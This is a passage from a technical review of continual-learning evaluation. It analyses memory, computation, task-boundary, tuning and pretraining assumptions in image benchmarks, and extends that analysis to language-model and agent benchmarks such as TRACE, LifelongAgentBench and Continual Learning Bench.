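| DER (one network per task) | 63.95 | 70.13 | 74.64 | 75.60 |
| FOSTER (doubles the network) | 66.22 | 67.67 | 73.53 | 77.28 |
| Weight space consolidation | 52.16 | 66.89 | 74.49 | 77.71 |
| Retraining from scratch | 46.15 | – | 69.96 | 78.94 |

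WA leads plain replay by almost 13 points with 20 images per class but has no lead with 200. FOSTER is still slightly better than replay with 200, but it takes four to five times as long to train.

The rise in plain replay's accuracy comes partly from extra training. The tenth task has 5,000 new images, and the buffer adds 1,800 stored ones if it holds 20 per class or 18,000 if it holds 200. One pass over the data therefore covers 6,800 or 23,000 images, and training time grows accordingly. In the protocol of Prabhu and colleagues, a larger archive would not add any training.

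The share of new images in each pass also falls, from 74% with the small buffer to 22% with the larger one and 10% when the learner keeps everything. The training mixture changes little from one task to the next, so the network stays close to its old weights. *Forget Forgetting* reports that accuracy on new tasks falls as the buffer grows, and concludes that the difficulty moves from keeping old knowledge to acquiring new knowledge.

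Part of that fall may instead come from a reduced bias toward the newest classes. A network with few stored images tends to assign too many inputs to those classes, which inflates its score on the newest task. A larger buffer corrects the bias, so the score would drop even if the network learned the new classes equally well.

Other results support the conclusion better. When the learner kept all the data, a network that started each task from fresh weights reached a lower training loss than one that continued from its old weights. Retraining from scratch also beat plain replay once the buffer held 300 images per class, but did worse with 200 or fewer. Dohare and colleagues observed loss of plasticity over 2,000 tasks, and signs of it appear here within ten.

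Weight space consolidation, the remedy proposed in *Forget Forgetting*, takes about as much training time as plain replay. After a short warm-up on each new task, it keeps the 20% of weights with the strongest and most consistent gradients and partly resets the rest, moving them halfway back to their values before the task. For the rest of the training it maintains a running average of the weights, which becomes the final network. With 200 images per class, the full method scored 73.57% in a separate set of runs, averaging alone 72.33% and resetting alone 70.81%. Most of the gain therefore came from averaging, which mainly keeps old knowledge stable, so the remedy is weaker evidence for the diagnosis than its overall score suggests.

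### Where memory still binds

The price of cloud storage doesn't matter for a device that isn't connected to the cloud. Verwimp and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that sent pictures of people's homes, some of them sensitive, to its manufacturer for labelling. If the robot learned on board, the pictures could stay in the house, but the robot would have little storage and computing power. On very small devices, reading and writing memory can use up to about 99% of the energy, so replaying from a large buffer drains the battery.

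Data that an organization must delete are a separate case. Prabhu and colleagues argue that a small buffer doesn't satisfy a duty to delete, because the learning algorithm can't be the one to choose which records to erase. This is a sound objection to justifying a cap of 2,000 images on privacy grounds. But a hospital with this duty still can't keep everything, so a protocol that stores all past data doesn't match its situation. A suitable test would remove particular records on particular dates, whatever the size of the buffer.

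Some streams are also too large to keep, such as the one in Farquhar and Gal's advertising system. Suppose that 350,000 photographs of 100 kilobytes each arrive every minute. One day's photographs take up about 50,000 gigabytes and cost about 1,000 dollars a month to store at Google's price. After a year the bill would be about 370,000 dollars a month. Text posts are several hundred times smaller, and most companies could keep them all. Wang and colleagues also mention that a buffer is hard to keep available throughout training, since a network connection can fail or be too slow.

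Verwimp and colleagues examine five uses of continual learning and find that computation is a central concern in all of them, while memory is a hard limit mainly on small devices. The table combines their cases with those from Farquhar and Gal and from Ghunaim and colleagues.

| Deployment | Old data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Company that regularly updates a model on its servers | can usually keep all of it | the main cost |
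| Correcting errors in a finished model | usually available | the main cost |
| Checking posts as they arrive | text is cheap to keep, pictures and video may not be | has to keep pace with the stream |
| Hospital that has to erase records | restricted by law | can often wait until night |
| Robot, phone or rover | small fixed store | limited by processor and battery |
| Agent that learns by trial and error | often keeps millions of experiences | new experience is costly to collect |

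A cap on computation suits the third and fifth rows, where a system has limited time or power. For a company that updates its model on its own servers, Verwimp and colleagues suggest instead requiring a method to match the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch, and scoring it by the computation it uses to get there. Results under a fixed budget can't show which method needs the least computation unless the experimenter repeats them at several budgets, since a method that wins at 40 iterations per step may never reach the required accuracy.

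## Task boundaries, repeated passes and tuning during training

A learner can stay within limits on memory and computation and still receive help during training that a deployed system would not get. The experimenter may tell it when each task ends, let it go through each task's data many times, choose its settings after trying them on the whole task sequence, or start it from a model that already recognises the "new" classes.

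### What methods do when a task ends

In the experiments of van de Ven and Tolias, the learner always knows when one task ends and the next begins. Most methods store something at that point.

| Method | What it does when a task ends |
|---|---|
| EWC | measures how important each weight was, using the finished task's data, and saves the weights |
| Synaptic intelligence | turns the sums it kept during training into importance values and saves the weights |
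| Learning without Forgetting | copies the network, so that the copy can label the next task's images |
| Generative replay | copies the generator and the classifier, which will produce and label the old data |
| iCaRL | picks which images of the new classes to keep and discards some older ones |
| Progressive networks | add a new set of units once the next task arrives |
| Replay from a reservoir | nothing |

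iCaRL chooses images one at a time so that the average of their features stays as close as possible to the average for the whole class. It can compute that average only when it has all the images of the class.

A late signal also does damage. If the signal that task 1 has ended reaches EWC 500 training steps into task 2, the weights have already moved, so the penalty protects values that perform worse on task 1. EWC also needs task 1's images to measure each weight's importance, and a system that processes images as they arrive may no longer have them.

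An experimenter can replace the task-boundary signal with a fixed schedule, for example by saving the weights every 1,000 steps. In CLEAR, Lin and colleagues in effect do this by cutting a gradually changing stream of photographs into periods with equal numbers of images, so the cuts don't mark any particular event. A model trained with EWC forgot hardly anything on this stream. If a stream changes abruptly, a scheduled cut may fall in the middle of a task or long after the change.

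### Streams without announced boundaries

In task-free continual learning, the learner receives one batch after another, with no signal when the task changes. Van de Ven and Tolias warn that their three scenarios no longer apply if tasks merge into one another. Since the learner doesn't know where a task starts and stops, it can't shuffle that task's data or make several passes over it.

Benchmark designers often blur the boundaries between tasks, so that each block contains mostly its own classes and a few examples of the others. For example, if each block of Split MNIST has 12,000 images and 10% of them come from the eight digits that belong to other tasks, the block contains 1,200 images of those digits, or 150 of each. In the last block, the network therefore still receives 150 new images of every old digit, almost as many as iCaRL would store with a buffer of 2,000 images.

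Blurring takes away the help a learner gets from clear task boundaries, but it also helps the learner by repeating old classes in the stream. Scores on blurred and sharply divided streams are comparable only if the report also gives the result of naive fine-tuning on both. GDumb beat its best rival by 16 points on a blurred version of CIFAR-10. It trains only on its final buffer, so it doesn't need boundaries, and the extra old images in the stream help it only by giving it a better choice of what to keep.

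Whole classes can also recur. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) uses a benchmark called Split AWA, in which each of 20 tasks draws five animals from the same set of 50. The same animal can therefore appear in several tasks, each time alongside different alternatives. If no animal is repeated within a task, each has a 61% chance of appearing in more than one task, so about 30 would be expected to recur. To keep the data new, the benchmark divides each animal's photographs among the tasks in which it appears.

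However, Split AWA is a weak test of whether a learner benefits from recurrence. Each task has its own output head, so the output weights for a returning animal start again from random values. The network can reuse what it learned about the animal only through its shared layers. The learner also receives a task label at test time. A stricter version would use one output per animal for the whole stream, so that training on a returning animal would continue from its earlier output weights.

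### Detecting a boundary from the model's uncertainty

A learner might find the task boundaries by itself. Farquhar and Gal trained a network on the clothing images of FashionMNIST with variational generative replay, a form of generative replay that keeps a probability distribution over the weights. The network's uncertainty, measured on each training batch, rose sharply at the start of every new task.

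Their measure is the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. Draw several sets of weights from the distribution, let each make a prediction for the same image, and compute

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the entropy. Suppose two sets of weights must choose between a shirt and a coat. If one gives the shirt 99% and the other gives it 1%, the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69. Each single prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so I is about 0.64. If both give the shirt 50%, I is 0. The measure is therefore high when the sets of weights disagree, which is typical of unfamiliar images, and low when they agree that an image is ambiguous.

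To use the signal, the program compares the uncertainty on new data with its running average before each pass and treats a jump above some threshold as a boundary. It then trains the image generator on data from the previous pass, which it must have kept in memory. Alternatively, it can train the generator alongside the classifier all the time, which takes more computation. For two classes of FashionMNIST, one pass covers 12,000 images, or about 9.4 MB, which is more memory than the networks in many small experiments take up.

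Farquhar and Gal demonstrated this with one method, one dataset and abrupt changes. If the data change gradually, the running average may rise along with the uncertainty, so no single jump would cross the threshold. Their first condition also makes detection harder, because it requires new images that make the network confidently predict an old class. If all sets of weights make the same confident mistake, the mutual information stays low.

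In many benchmarks, new labels reveal when a task begins. On Split MNIST, the first image labeled 2 marks the start of a new task. Even if task boundaries aren't announced, a method can detect them by watching for new labels. That method would fail on CLEAR, where the set of labels stays the same. A test for task-free learning should therefore include changes that don't introduce new labels.

### One pass over the data

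A known boundary also lets the learner train on a task until it has mastered it. For their Split MNIST results, van de Ven and Tolias trained for 2,000 steps of 128 images per task, or about 21 passes over each task's data. In single-pass training, also called online learning, the learner may use each new example for only one update, unless the example is stored in its buffer.

Li and colleagues ran the methods in LibContinual with a single pass over the data, in batches of ten images. The table compares their single-pass results on CIFAR-100 with their reproductions of each method under its published settings on 100 classes. The published settings differ in optimiser, buffer and sometimes number of tasks, so the changes are only approximate. Figures are accuracy in per cent, either final or averaged over the stages.

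| Method | Measure | Published settings | Single pass | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | average | 63.67 | 19.74 | −43.93 |
| WA | final | 51.62 | 9.52 | −42.10 |
| Learning without Forgetting | average | 44.88 | 13.53 | −31.35 |
| EWC | final | 10.95 | 5.27 | −5.68 |
| OCM | final | 43.91 | 41.20 | −2.71 |
| DualPrompt | final | 83.22 | 76.22 | −7.00 |
| L2P | final | 82.85 | 79.07 | −3.78 |
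| RanPAC | final | 91.83 | 88.14 | −3.69 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | final | 78.91 | 79.42 | +0.51 |

Methods that train a whole network from scratch over many passes lose the most. OCM also trains from scratch but loses little, because it was designed for single-pass streams. The last four methods start from pretrained models and train only small added components or a final classifier, so they need few updates.

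EWC lost little accuracy because its accuracy was already low. Its 5.27% is about half of what it would get by knowing only the last of the ten tasks, so it had not learned even that task well. On CIFAR-10, EWC scored exactly 10% in every run, the same as a network that gives every image the same label. These scores are weak evidence about forgetting because the network had learned so little.

Chaudhry and colleagues found the same weakness in EWC, which did only slightly better than training without protection in their single-pass tests. They showed that it needs several passes and an oversized network to work well. A plausible reason is that EWC's penalty assumes that training has minimized the old task's loss. On their version of CIFAR-100, a task has 2,500 images and a batch has ten, so a single pass gives 250 updates.

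Chaudhry and colleagues propose the learning curve area to separate slow learning from forgetting. It averages a model's accuracy on a new task before training and after each of the first few batches. Suppose two models both start at 20% and reach 80% after two batches, but after the first batch one is at 60% and the other at 30%. Their areas are 0.53 and 0.43. In their tests, most methods had similar areas, so those that prevented forgetting didn't learn new tasks much faster.

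The single-pass rule suits sensor data that a device can't keep, and Li and colleagues add that privacy rules may force a system to train on data once and discard them. A company that already has the current month's data on disk has no such reason to train on them only once. Lin and colleagues left the rule out of CLEAR because using each example once doesn't make a method fast. Instead, they gave every method roughly the same buffer and training time.

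### Choosing settings with the whole sequence in view

Every method has hyperparameters, settings that the experimenter fixes before training, such as the learning rate or EWC's penalty strength λ. Researchers usually choose them by running the entire sequence once for each candidate value and keeping the value with the best average accuracy over all tasks.

Suppose that λ = 100 gives 95% accuracy after two tasks but 60% after five, while λ = 10,000 gives 90% and 85%. The search picks 10,000. A deployed system that has finished only two tasks would pick 100, because that value has the higher accuracy so far. By the time the mistake becomes apparent on the fifth task, the system has already forgotten the first.

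Van de Ven and Tolias object to this practice even if the experimenter uses separate validation images, because choosing a value after five tasks requires keeping images from the first. Their example is a method by Wu and colleagues that corrects its bias towards new classes after every task, using validation images from all tasks so far. Those images act as a second buffer, which a limit on stored training images would not cover.

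They nevertheless ran full searches for the methods they compared, and chose the values by accuracy on the test sets, to give the alternatives to generative replay the best possible chance. With penalty strengths several orders of magnitude above the usual range, EWC did well on Split MNIST with task labels, although several earlier reports had found it uncompetitive there.

EWC needed such large values of λ, they explain, because two digits are so easy to tell apart. EWC's importance values are averages of squared gradients, and the gradient with respect to the score of the predicted digit is 1 minus its probability. If the network gives that digit a probability of 90%, the squared gradient is 0.01, and at 99.9% it is 0.000001. The importance values can shrink by a factor of 10,000 as the network becomes more confident, and λ has to grow by the same factor to keep the penalty equally strong.

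A narrow search can therefore make a sound method look bad. But poor tuning doesn't explain why EWC fails without task labels, since it still failed with this generous search.

Searching for hyperparameters is also expensive. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, try 30 random combinations of settings for each method, each with five class orders, or 150 runs per method. Prabhu and colleagues calculated that one run on CLEAR cost $100, so a search of this size would cost $15,000 at that price. A limit on computation per training step doesn't cover the search.

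### Tuning on a few early tasks

Chaudhry and colleagues allow a search for settings only on a few tasks that don't count towards the result. In their tests, each sequence has 20 tasks, and the learner can make any number of passes over the first three to compare settings. The experimenter then fixes the best setting, resets the network and trains it in one pass over the other 17. Chaudhry and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that a real application has some similar tasks available for tuning.

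Under this protocol, they tested A-GEM, a faster version of gradient episodic memory. The original method has one constraint for each old task, whereas A-GEM only requires that the average loss over all stored examples does not rise. It computes the gradient g on the new data and the gradient r on a random batch of stored examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · r is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

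g̃ = g − (g · r / r · r) r

For g = (1, −1) and r = (0, 1), the dot product is −1 and the projected gradient is (1, 0). A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM, about 100 times faster, and needed a tenth of the memory. It had the best average accuracy on three of the four benchmarks.

Three tasks may be too few to choose some settings. The right penalty strength for EWC depends on how many old tasks it protects, and the error that Huszár found in its penalties appears only from the third task onwards. A value that works for three tasks can be too weak or too strong for 17. The protocol also assumes that early and late tasks come from the same source. On CLEAR, where cameras and clothes change over the years, settings chosen on the first three periods would be used on increasingly different data.

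The protocol is strict about training but gives the learner a task label at test time. It also imposes single-pass training and the tuning rule together, so it is unclear which of the two causes a low score.

### Tuning on one dataset and testing on another

Cha and Cho build two sequences from different data, with the same number of tasks and classes per task. They choose the settings on the first sequence and apply them unchanged to the second. A company could do the same by simulating its future stream with public data. In one test, they drew two non-overlapping sets of 100 ImageNet classes and split each into ten tasks. In others, they tuned on CIFAR images and evaluated on ImageNet photographs, or the reverse.

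On the first dataset, newer methods generally outperformed older ones, as their papers reported. On the second, FOSTER, BEEF and MEMO did worse than the older methods WA, BiC and PODNet. DER, which adds a network for every task, performed well on both. BEEF's training broke down for some random seeds, even with its original settings. In further tests, iCaRL usually did worse than plain replay.

The pattern was similar for methods that start from a pretrained model. Cha and Cho chose settings on the bird dataset CUB-200 and tested on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. DualPrompt fell behind the older L2P, and EASE, which had matched RanPAC on CUB-200, did much worse than RanPAC on both test sets. RanPAC usually performed best but became unstable in some tests where the data differed strongly from the tuning data.

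Cha and Cho conclude from more than 8,000 experiments that the usual practice overestimates most recent methods. Many papers even choose settings directly on the test data, and Cha and Cho list the papers that introduced BiC, WA, DER and FOSTER among them. DER's results transferred but FOSTER's didn't, so knowing that a paper tuned on test data isn't enough to predict whether its results will transfer.

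The experiments measure how well settings transfer, which depends only partly on forgetting. Cha and Cho also searched over general settings such as the learning rate and batch size, and a learning rate chosen for birds may suit drawings badly whatever the method. Random search also covers a smaller share of the combinations for methods with more settings. With two settings of four values each, 30 draws can cover most of the 16 combinations, but with five such settings they cover at most 3% of the 1,024. A method with many settings is then more likely to end up with a combination that happened to suit the first dataset. A practitioner would face the same difficulty, though, so it is a disadvantage of such methods in practice.

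A third option is to adjust the settings while the stream runs. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) compares frameworks that fix the settings throughout training with dynamic ones that keep adapting them. De Lange and colleagues proposed a dynamic procedure for tests with task labels. For each new task, it first finds the learning rate that works best when the old tasks are ignored. It then starts with strong protection for the old tasks and weakens it until the network learns the new task almost as well as it did without protection. The procedure needs no old or future data, but Cha and Cho point out that it requires extra training and has settings of its own, such as how much accuracy on the new task the learner may give up.

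### Classes the pretrained model already knows

A pretrained model can contain information about future tasks before the stream begins. Cha and Cho use a model pretrained on ImageNet, and ImageNet-R consists of drawings, sculptures and other renderings of 200 ImageNet classes. When a benchmark introduces these classes as new, the model has already been trained on photographs of them.

In the single-pass tests of Li and colleagues, no method trained from scratch reached 8% on ImageNet-R, while methods with pretrained image models reached between 63% and 87%. The two best, MoE-Adapter4CL (86.59%) and RAPF (79.52%), start from CLIP, a model trained on more than 400 million image-text pairs. On CIFAR-100, they scored 79.42% and 71.54%, well below RanPAC's 88.14%. Li and colleagues attribute the spread on ImageNet-R to the methods' robustness and flexibility. CLIP's training data probably included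 many drawings and artworks, which would also explain part of the spread.

SimpleCIL, which only averages pretrained features, was far less accurate on ImageNet-A than on the birds, even though ImageNet-A consists of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A's designers chose photographs that ImageNet-trained networks misclassify, so overlap depends on the images as well as the class names.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of overlap, because the models differ in size, training method and data. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, once on all the data and once without the classes that the benchmark later presents as new. The drop in accuracy would show how much of the result came from having already seen those classes.

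CLEAR offers another safeguard. Lin and colleagues pretrained a model on 700,000 unlabelled photographs from before the labelled stream starts, so the model can't have seen a camera or a costume that appeared later. EWC's accuracy on the following period was 77.1% with a network trained from scratch and 91.1% with a linear classifier on the pretrained model's features. The pretrained network was also larger, so the gain doesn't come from the extra data alone.

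The same benchmark has a less obvious problem when used to evaluate learners that start from CLIP. Lin and colleagues used CLIP to find candidate images for each class, keeping the 0.1% that best matched a description, and paid people to remove the mistakes. Photographs of cameras that CLIP failed to recognise, for example, never entered the camera class. A learner that starts from CLIP would therefore be tested without the images that CLIP gets most wrong.

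### Testing on later data

Most benchmarks randomly draw a task's training and test images from the same source. For CLEAR, Lin and colleagues instead train a model on the data up to one period and test it on data from the next. The test images then become training images for the following model.

To measure the difference, they also ran an ordinary test, training on 70% of each period's labelled images and testing on the other 30%. The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over the periods.

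| Method | Starting point | Same period, 70% for training | Next period, 70% for training | Next period, all for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | from scratch | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.1 |
| Plain replay | from scratch | 77.3 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| GDumb | from scratch | 66.0 | 64.3 | 67.4 |
| EWC | pretrained features | 91.6 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| Plain replay | pretrained features | 91.7 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
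| GDumb | pretrained features | 85.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |

When networks were trained from scratch, accuracy on the next period was 1.7 to 2.8 points lower than on the current period across all the methods tested. With pretrained features, the gap was 0.5 to 1.2 points. The gap widens with time. A model trained on the first period with pretrained features scored 90% on that period and 82% on the tenth, an average drop of just under a point per period.

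The last column is higher than the fourth because training on all the images gives the learner 3,300 per period instead of 2,310. For a network trained from scratch, the extra data more than makes up for the gap, so the realistic protocol gives a higher score than the protocol it was meant to correct. Only the difference between the third and fourth columns measures the effect of time, because both use the same amount of training data.

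The rule also affects which data are worth storing. When the learner trained only on its buffer, with pretrained features, an even sample of all past periods gave 89.5% accuracy on the next period, while keeping only the newest images gave 91.1%. Because the buffer holds one period's images, keeping only the newest is close to naive fine-tuning, yet it came within 0.3 points of the best method. It also did better on past periods in the ordinary test, with 91.7% against 90.6%. On CLEAR, forgetting lowers accuracy so little that a buffer of old images brings no clear benefit.

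Testing on the next period leaves no older labelled images for measuring forgetting, because they have all gone into training. Lin and colleagues accept this because accuracy on outdated data may matter less. That is reasonable for a service that sorts this year's photographs. But a model for a rover that returns to sandy ground, or for a hospital whose earlier patients come back, needs to be tested on both later and earlier data, which means holding back some labelled examples from every period.

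## The constraints applied to language models and agents

A large language model is a network trained to continue text, and it can learn from a sequence of tasks without any change to its weights. It can keep notes and read them before the next task. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional assignments, describes both ways of learning with one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

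Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them, and e for the new experience. The primes mark the values after the update U. EWC changes θ and keeps its importance values in s. A system that only takes notes changes s but not θ.

Most work on the note-taking route concerns agents, which are language models inside programs that let them act, for example by running commands, and show them the results. Agents can also learn by updating their weights, as in *Agent-Dice* (2026), which trains agents that operate graphical interfaces and software tools. If the weights stay fixed, new training can't overwrite old abilities, but the system can still lose a note, rewrite it badly or apply it to the wrong task.

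### What each constraint becomes

In real use, a language model often gets the task label from the user's request. A user who asks for a summary of a council meeting has named the task, so hiding it from the model would make the test less realistic. But a benchmark that puts the same sentence before every item of a task gives a more consistent label than users do. A program could match the sentence and load separate weights for each task, much as a multi-head network picks a head.

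Language models automatically meet the condition of a shared output head because they use one vocabulary for every task. Adapters can reintroduce separate parts for each task. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A system with one adapter per task must determine which one to load.

The ban on retraining does little to constrain a model with frozen weights, which could store every document it has processed and still comply. If the ban is meant to protect privacy, the stored text matters as much as a buffer of old images.

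A fixed budget would also count different things for the two kinds of learner:

| Budget | Model that updates its weights | Model that keeps records |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | replay text, adapters, copies of old weights | notes, transcripts, search index |
| Work to learn | training steps on new and old text | model calls that write or revise notes |
| Work to answer | nothing extra with a single set of weights | old text read into the prompt, searches |

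Suppose an adapter for a model with 7 billion weights adds matrices of rank 8 in two places in each of 32 layers. It has about 4.2 million weights, which take up 8.4 MB at two bytes each. The same space holds about 2.1 million tokens of plain text. Tokens are the word fragments that models read, and they average about four characters in English. The text requires no training, but the model has to reread the relevant part for every task, whereas the adapter adds almost no computation to each answer.

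### Lifelong language learning in 2021

Language researchers applied several of these constraints before today's chat models existed. In 2021, Hussain, Holla and colleagues set four conditions in *Towards a robust experimental framework and benchmark for lifelong language learning*: several different kinds of task, no explicit task identifiers, no access to past training data except what is kept in a memory, and limited storage.

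In one existing benchmark, a model learns five text classification datasets in turn and uses one output head for all 38 classes. A news article can be both about politics and negative in tone, but the benchmark allows only one correct label. So while the model learns topics, training penalises it for giving any probability to a sentiment label, even an accurate one.

The labels also reveal the task during training, because only the current task's classes occur. With a separate head for each task, the model reached 72.7%, close to the 73.7% of a model trained on all five datasets together. But separate heads also need the task label at test time, which the shared-head test doesn't provide, so Hussain and colleagues go too far in concluding that almost all the forgetting came from the benchmark's design.

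In their own framework, the model reads a text and a statement that puts the task in words, then predicts whether the statement is true of the text. One output serves every task, and the wording of the statements varies so that the model can't treat a fixed phrase as a label. The model makes a single pass through the main sequence, which has five tasks with 10,000 training examples each, in the order that proved hardest of all 120 possible orders.

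Final accuracy was 68.3% without protection against forgetting. Plain replay, which stored about a tenth of the examples, raised it to 76.2%. A-GEM reached 74.3%, and MbPA++, which also adapts the model to similar stored examples at test time, reached 76.5%. Neither was significantly better than plain replay. Separate models for each task averaged 80.6%.

Most of the statements are false, so a model that always answered "false" would score above 50%. A score of 68.3% is therefore closer to complete forgetting than it looks. The replay buffer also grows with the stream, which breaks the fourth condition. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge this and call for better solutions.

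### TRACE

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, built a sequence for chat models that includes writing as well as classification. They avoided the usual text datasets because developers had already used many of them to train chat models. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) gives the main order of the eight tasks:

1. judging the stance of Chinese social media posts
2. classifying central bank statements as favouring higher or lower interest rates (FOMC)
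3. summarising council meetings
4. completing Python code
5. answering school science questions
6. and 7. solving two sets of arithmetic problems
8. simplifying German news articles

Each task has 5,000 training examples. *Analytic Subspace Routing* also uses a second task order, which starts with arithmetic and ends with science. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, every input includes a prompt that identifies its task.

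TRACE reports the average final score and backward transfer. It averages backward transfer over all tasks, including the last, which can't contribute. For the invented three-task run in the opening section, this gives −0.12 instead of the usual formula's −0.18, so TRACE's figures look slightly better. The benchmark also measures how much training changes the model's general abilities, instruction following and safety.

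The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion weights. The last column is its accuracy on grade-school maths problems, which are not among the eight tasks.

| Method | Average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, six examples in the prompt | 38.9 | – | 26.1 |
| Fine-tuning in sequence | 48.7 | −8.3 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning one LoRA adapter in sequence | 12.7 | −45.7 | 14.7 |
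| Replay of 10% of old data | 55.5 | +2.6 | 3.0 |

Replay had the best average and no forgetting by the usual measures, but the model still lost nearly all its ability to solve maths problems, as it did without replay. The buffer protected the tasks whose data it held, along with some general instructions that Wang and colleagues had added. A language model gains many abilities from its original training, and a company that adapts it usually doesn't have that training data.

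The benchmark measures general ability by averaging six tests, which obscures the replay model's loss in maths. The average fell by only 2.3 points because gains in reading comprehension and multilingual question answering offset most of that loss.

The model may also have changed how it answers. The two arithmetic tasks train it to reply with only a number, while the maths test prompts it to work step by step. When Wang and colleagues trained on examples with written reasoning, maths accuracy was 12.7 points higher than after ordinary sequential training. Some of the apparent forgetting therefore probably comes from a habit of skipping the working.

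As a baseline, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each task on only 500 examples, and the copies averaged 57.6. That beats the shared model trained in sequence on ten times as much data, and it also beats replay. Eight full copies would take up a lot of storage, but eight adapters of the size calculated above could replace them in only 67 MB if they performed as well. TRACE is therefore a better test of damage to general abilities than of forgetting among the eight tasks.

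### Ample replay on TRACE

*Forget Forgetting* found that large buffers shift the difficulty from retaining old image classes to learning new ones. It repeats the experiment on TRACE with a model of about one billion weights and a buffer that holds between 20% and 80% of all earlier training data. The table gives the average score over the eight tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. Naive fine-tuning scored 0.35 and took about 137 minutes.

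| | 20% stored | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Averaging the saved models of all tasks | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Weight space consolidation | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Minutes of training, plain replay | 315 | 351 | 395 | 449 |

Plain replay took two to three times as long as naive fine-tuning and improved the score by at most 0.05. With the smallest buffer, it scored lower than naive fine-tuning. Storing more than 40% of the data didn't help, so ample memory alone is not enough for this sequence. The paper's method, weight space consolidation, outperformed plain replay at every buffer size.

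Much of that lead comes from one task, the central bank statements, where weight space consolidation scored 0.57 and plain replay 0.13 with 60% stored. Without that task, the gap between their averages shrinks from 0.08 to 0.03. At other buffer sizes, plain replay scored as low as 0.01 on the same task, far below what guessing among a few labels would give.

The scoring rule is a likely cause. *SAE-FD* explains that a classification answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly, so a model that picks the right label but adds a sentence of explanation scores zero. Averages on TRACE can therefore vary widely with the format of the answers, and a fair comparison should also report how many answers were valid labels.

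### Replaying past successes to an agent

*LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with frozen weights on 1,396 tasks in a fixed order. The agent queries a database in 500 tasks, runs commands on a computer in another 500, and searches a knowledge graph (a store of linked facts) in the remaining 396. The tasks overlap in the skills they need, such as sorting results or changing file permissions. Before each task, the records of the agent's most recent successes are added to its prompt.

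The table gives the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

| Past successes in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Operating system | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Knowledge graph | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.33 | out of memory | out of memory |

The large gain on the database may come mostly from learning the answer format rather than learning about databases. Zheng and colleagues list wrongly formatted answers among the common failures, and a single past success shows the right format. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, scored 0.74 with no past records and gained almost nothing from them. The larger Qwen2.5-32B started at 0.82 and scored lower with any number of records tested.

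They also propose splitting the records into groups, asking the model once per group and taking a vote. For the knowledge graph with 16 records, this cut the prompt from 56,409 tokens to 11,002. A prompt with a single record takes 9,390 tokens, so the 11,002 is probably for just one of the 16 groups. All 16 together would take about 176,000 tokens, three times as many as the undivided prompt, so grouping saves working memory but requires more computation.

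On the database, the vote raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 0.61 to 0.75. But the same model had already scored 0.75 with 16 undivided records in the main experiment, so the gain is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same setup.

Each task runs once, so the benchmark measures whether old records help with new tasks, but not whether the agent can still do the old ones.

### Separating learning from ability

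A strong model can score well on a sequence without learning anything from it. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice, once with its history and once with each problem in isolation. They then compute

gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 0.40 without its history and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, the gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 25% of the possible improvement. Whatever the model learned in its original training counts equally in both runs.

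The benchmark has about 300 problems in six domains, and each domain has a hidden regularity for the agent to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database that has cryptic column names and lists some prices in cents and others in dollars. It may run up to 15 trial queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. After question 20, the database changes without warning, and some of what the agent learned becomes false. In another domain, the agent plays 120 hands of poker against opponents with fixed habits, and two of the opponents return later.

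The table shows the gain and the dollar cost of running the model for systems built on two models. Mem0 extracts facts from each step and retrieves the ten most relevant. ACE keeps a playbook and revises it after every problem. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that compress long histories.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 30.4 |
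| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 18.3 |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for the notepads and for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history with the same model, but not for Mem0, which had the same gain as the full history at the same cost.

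*SCLATE* (2026) found similarly mixed results in 346 rounds of another benchmark. With all ten models, every memory system did better than no memory, but an added system did worse than the agent's built-in notes in 11 of 50 comparisons.

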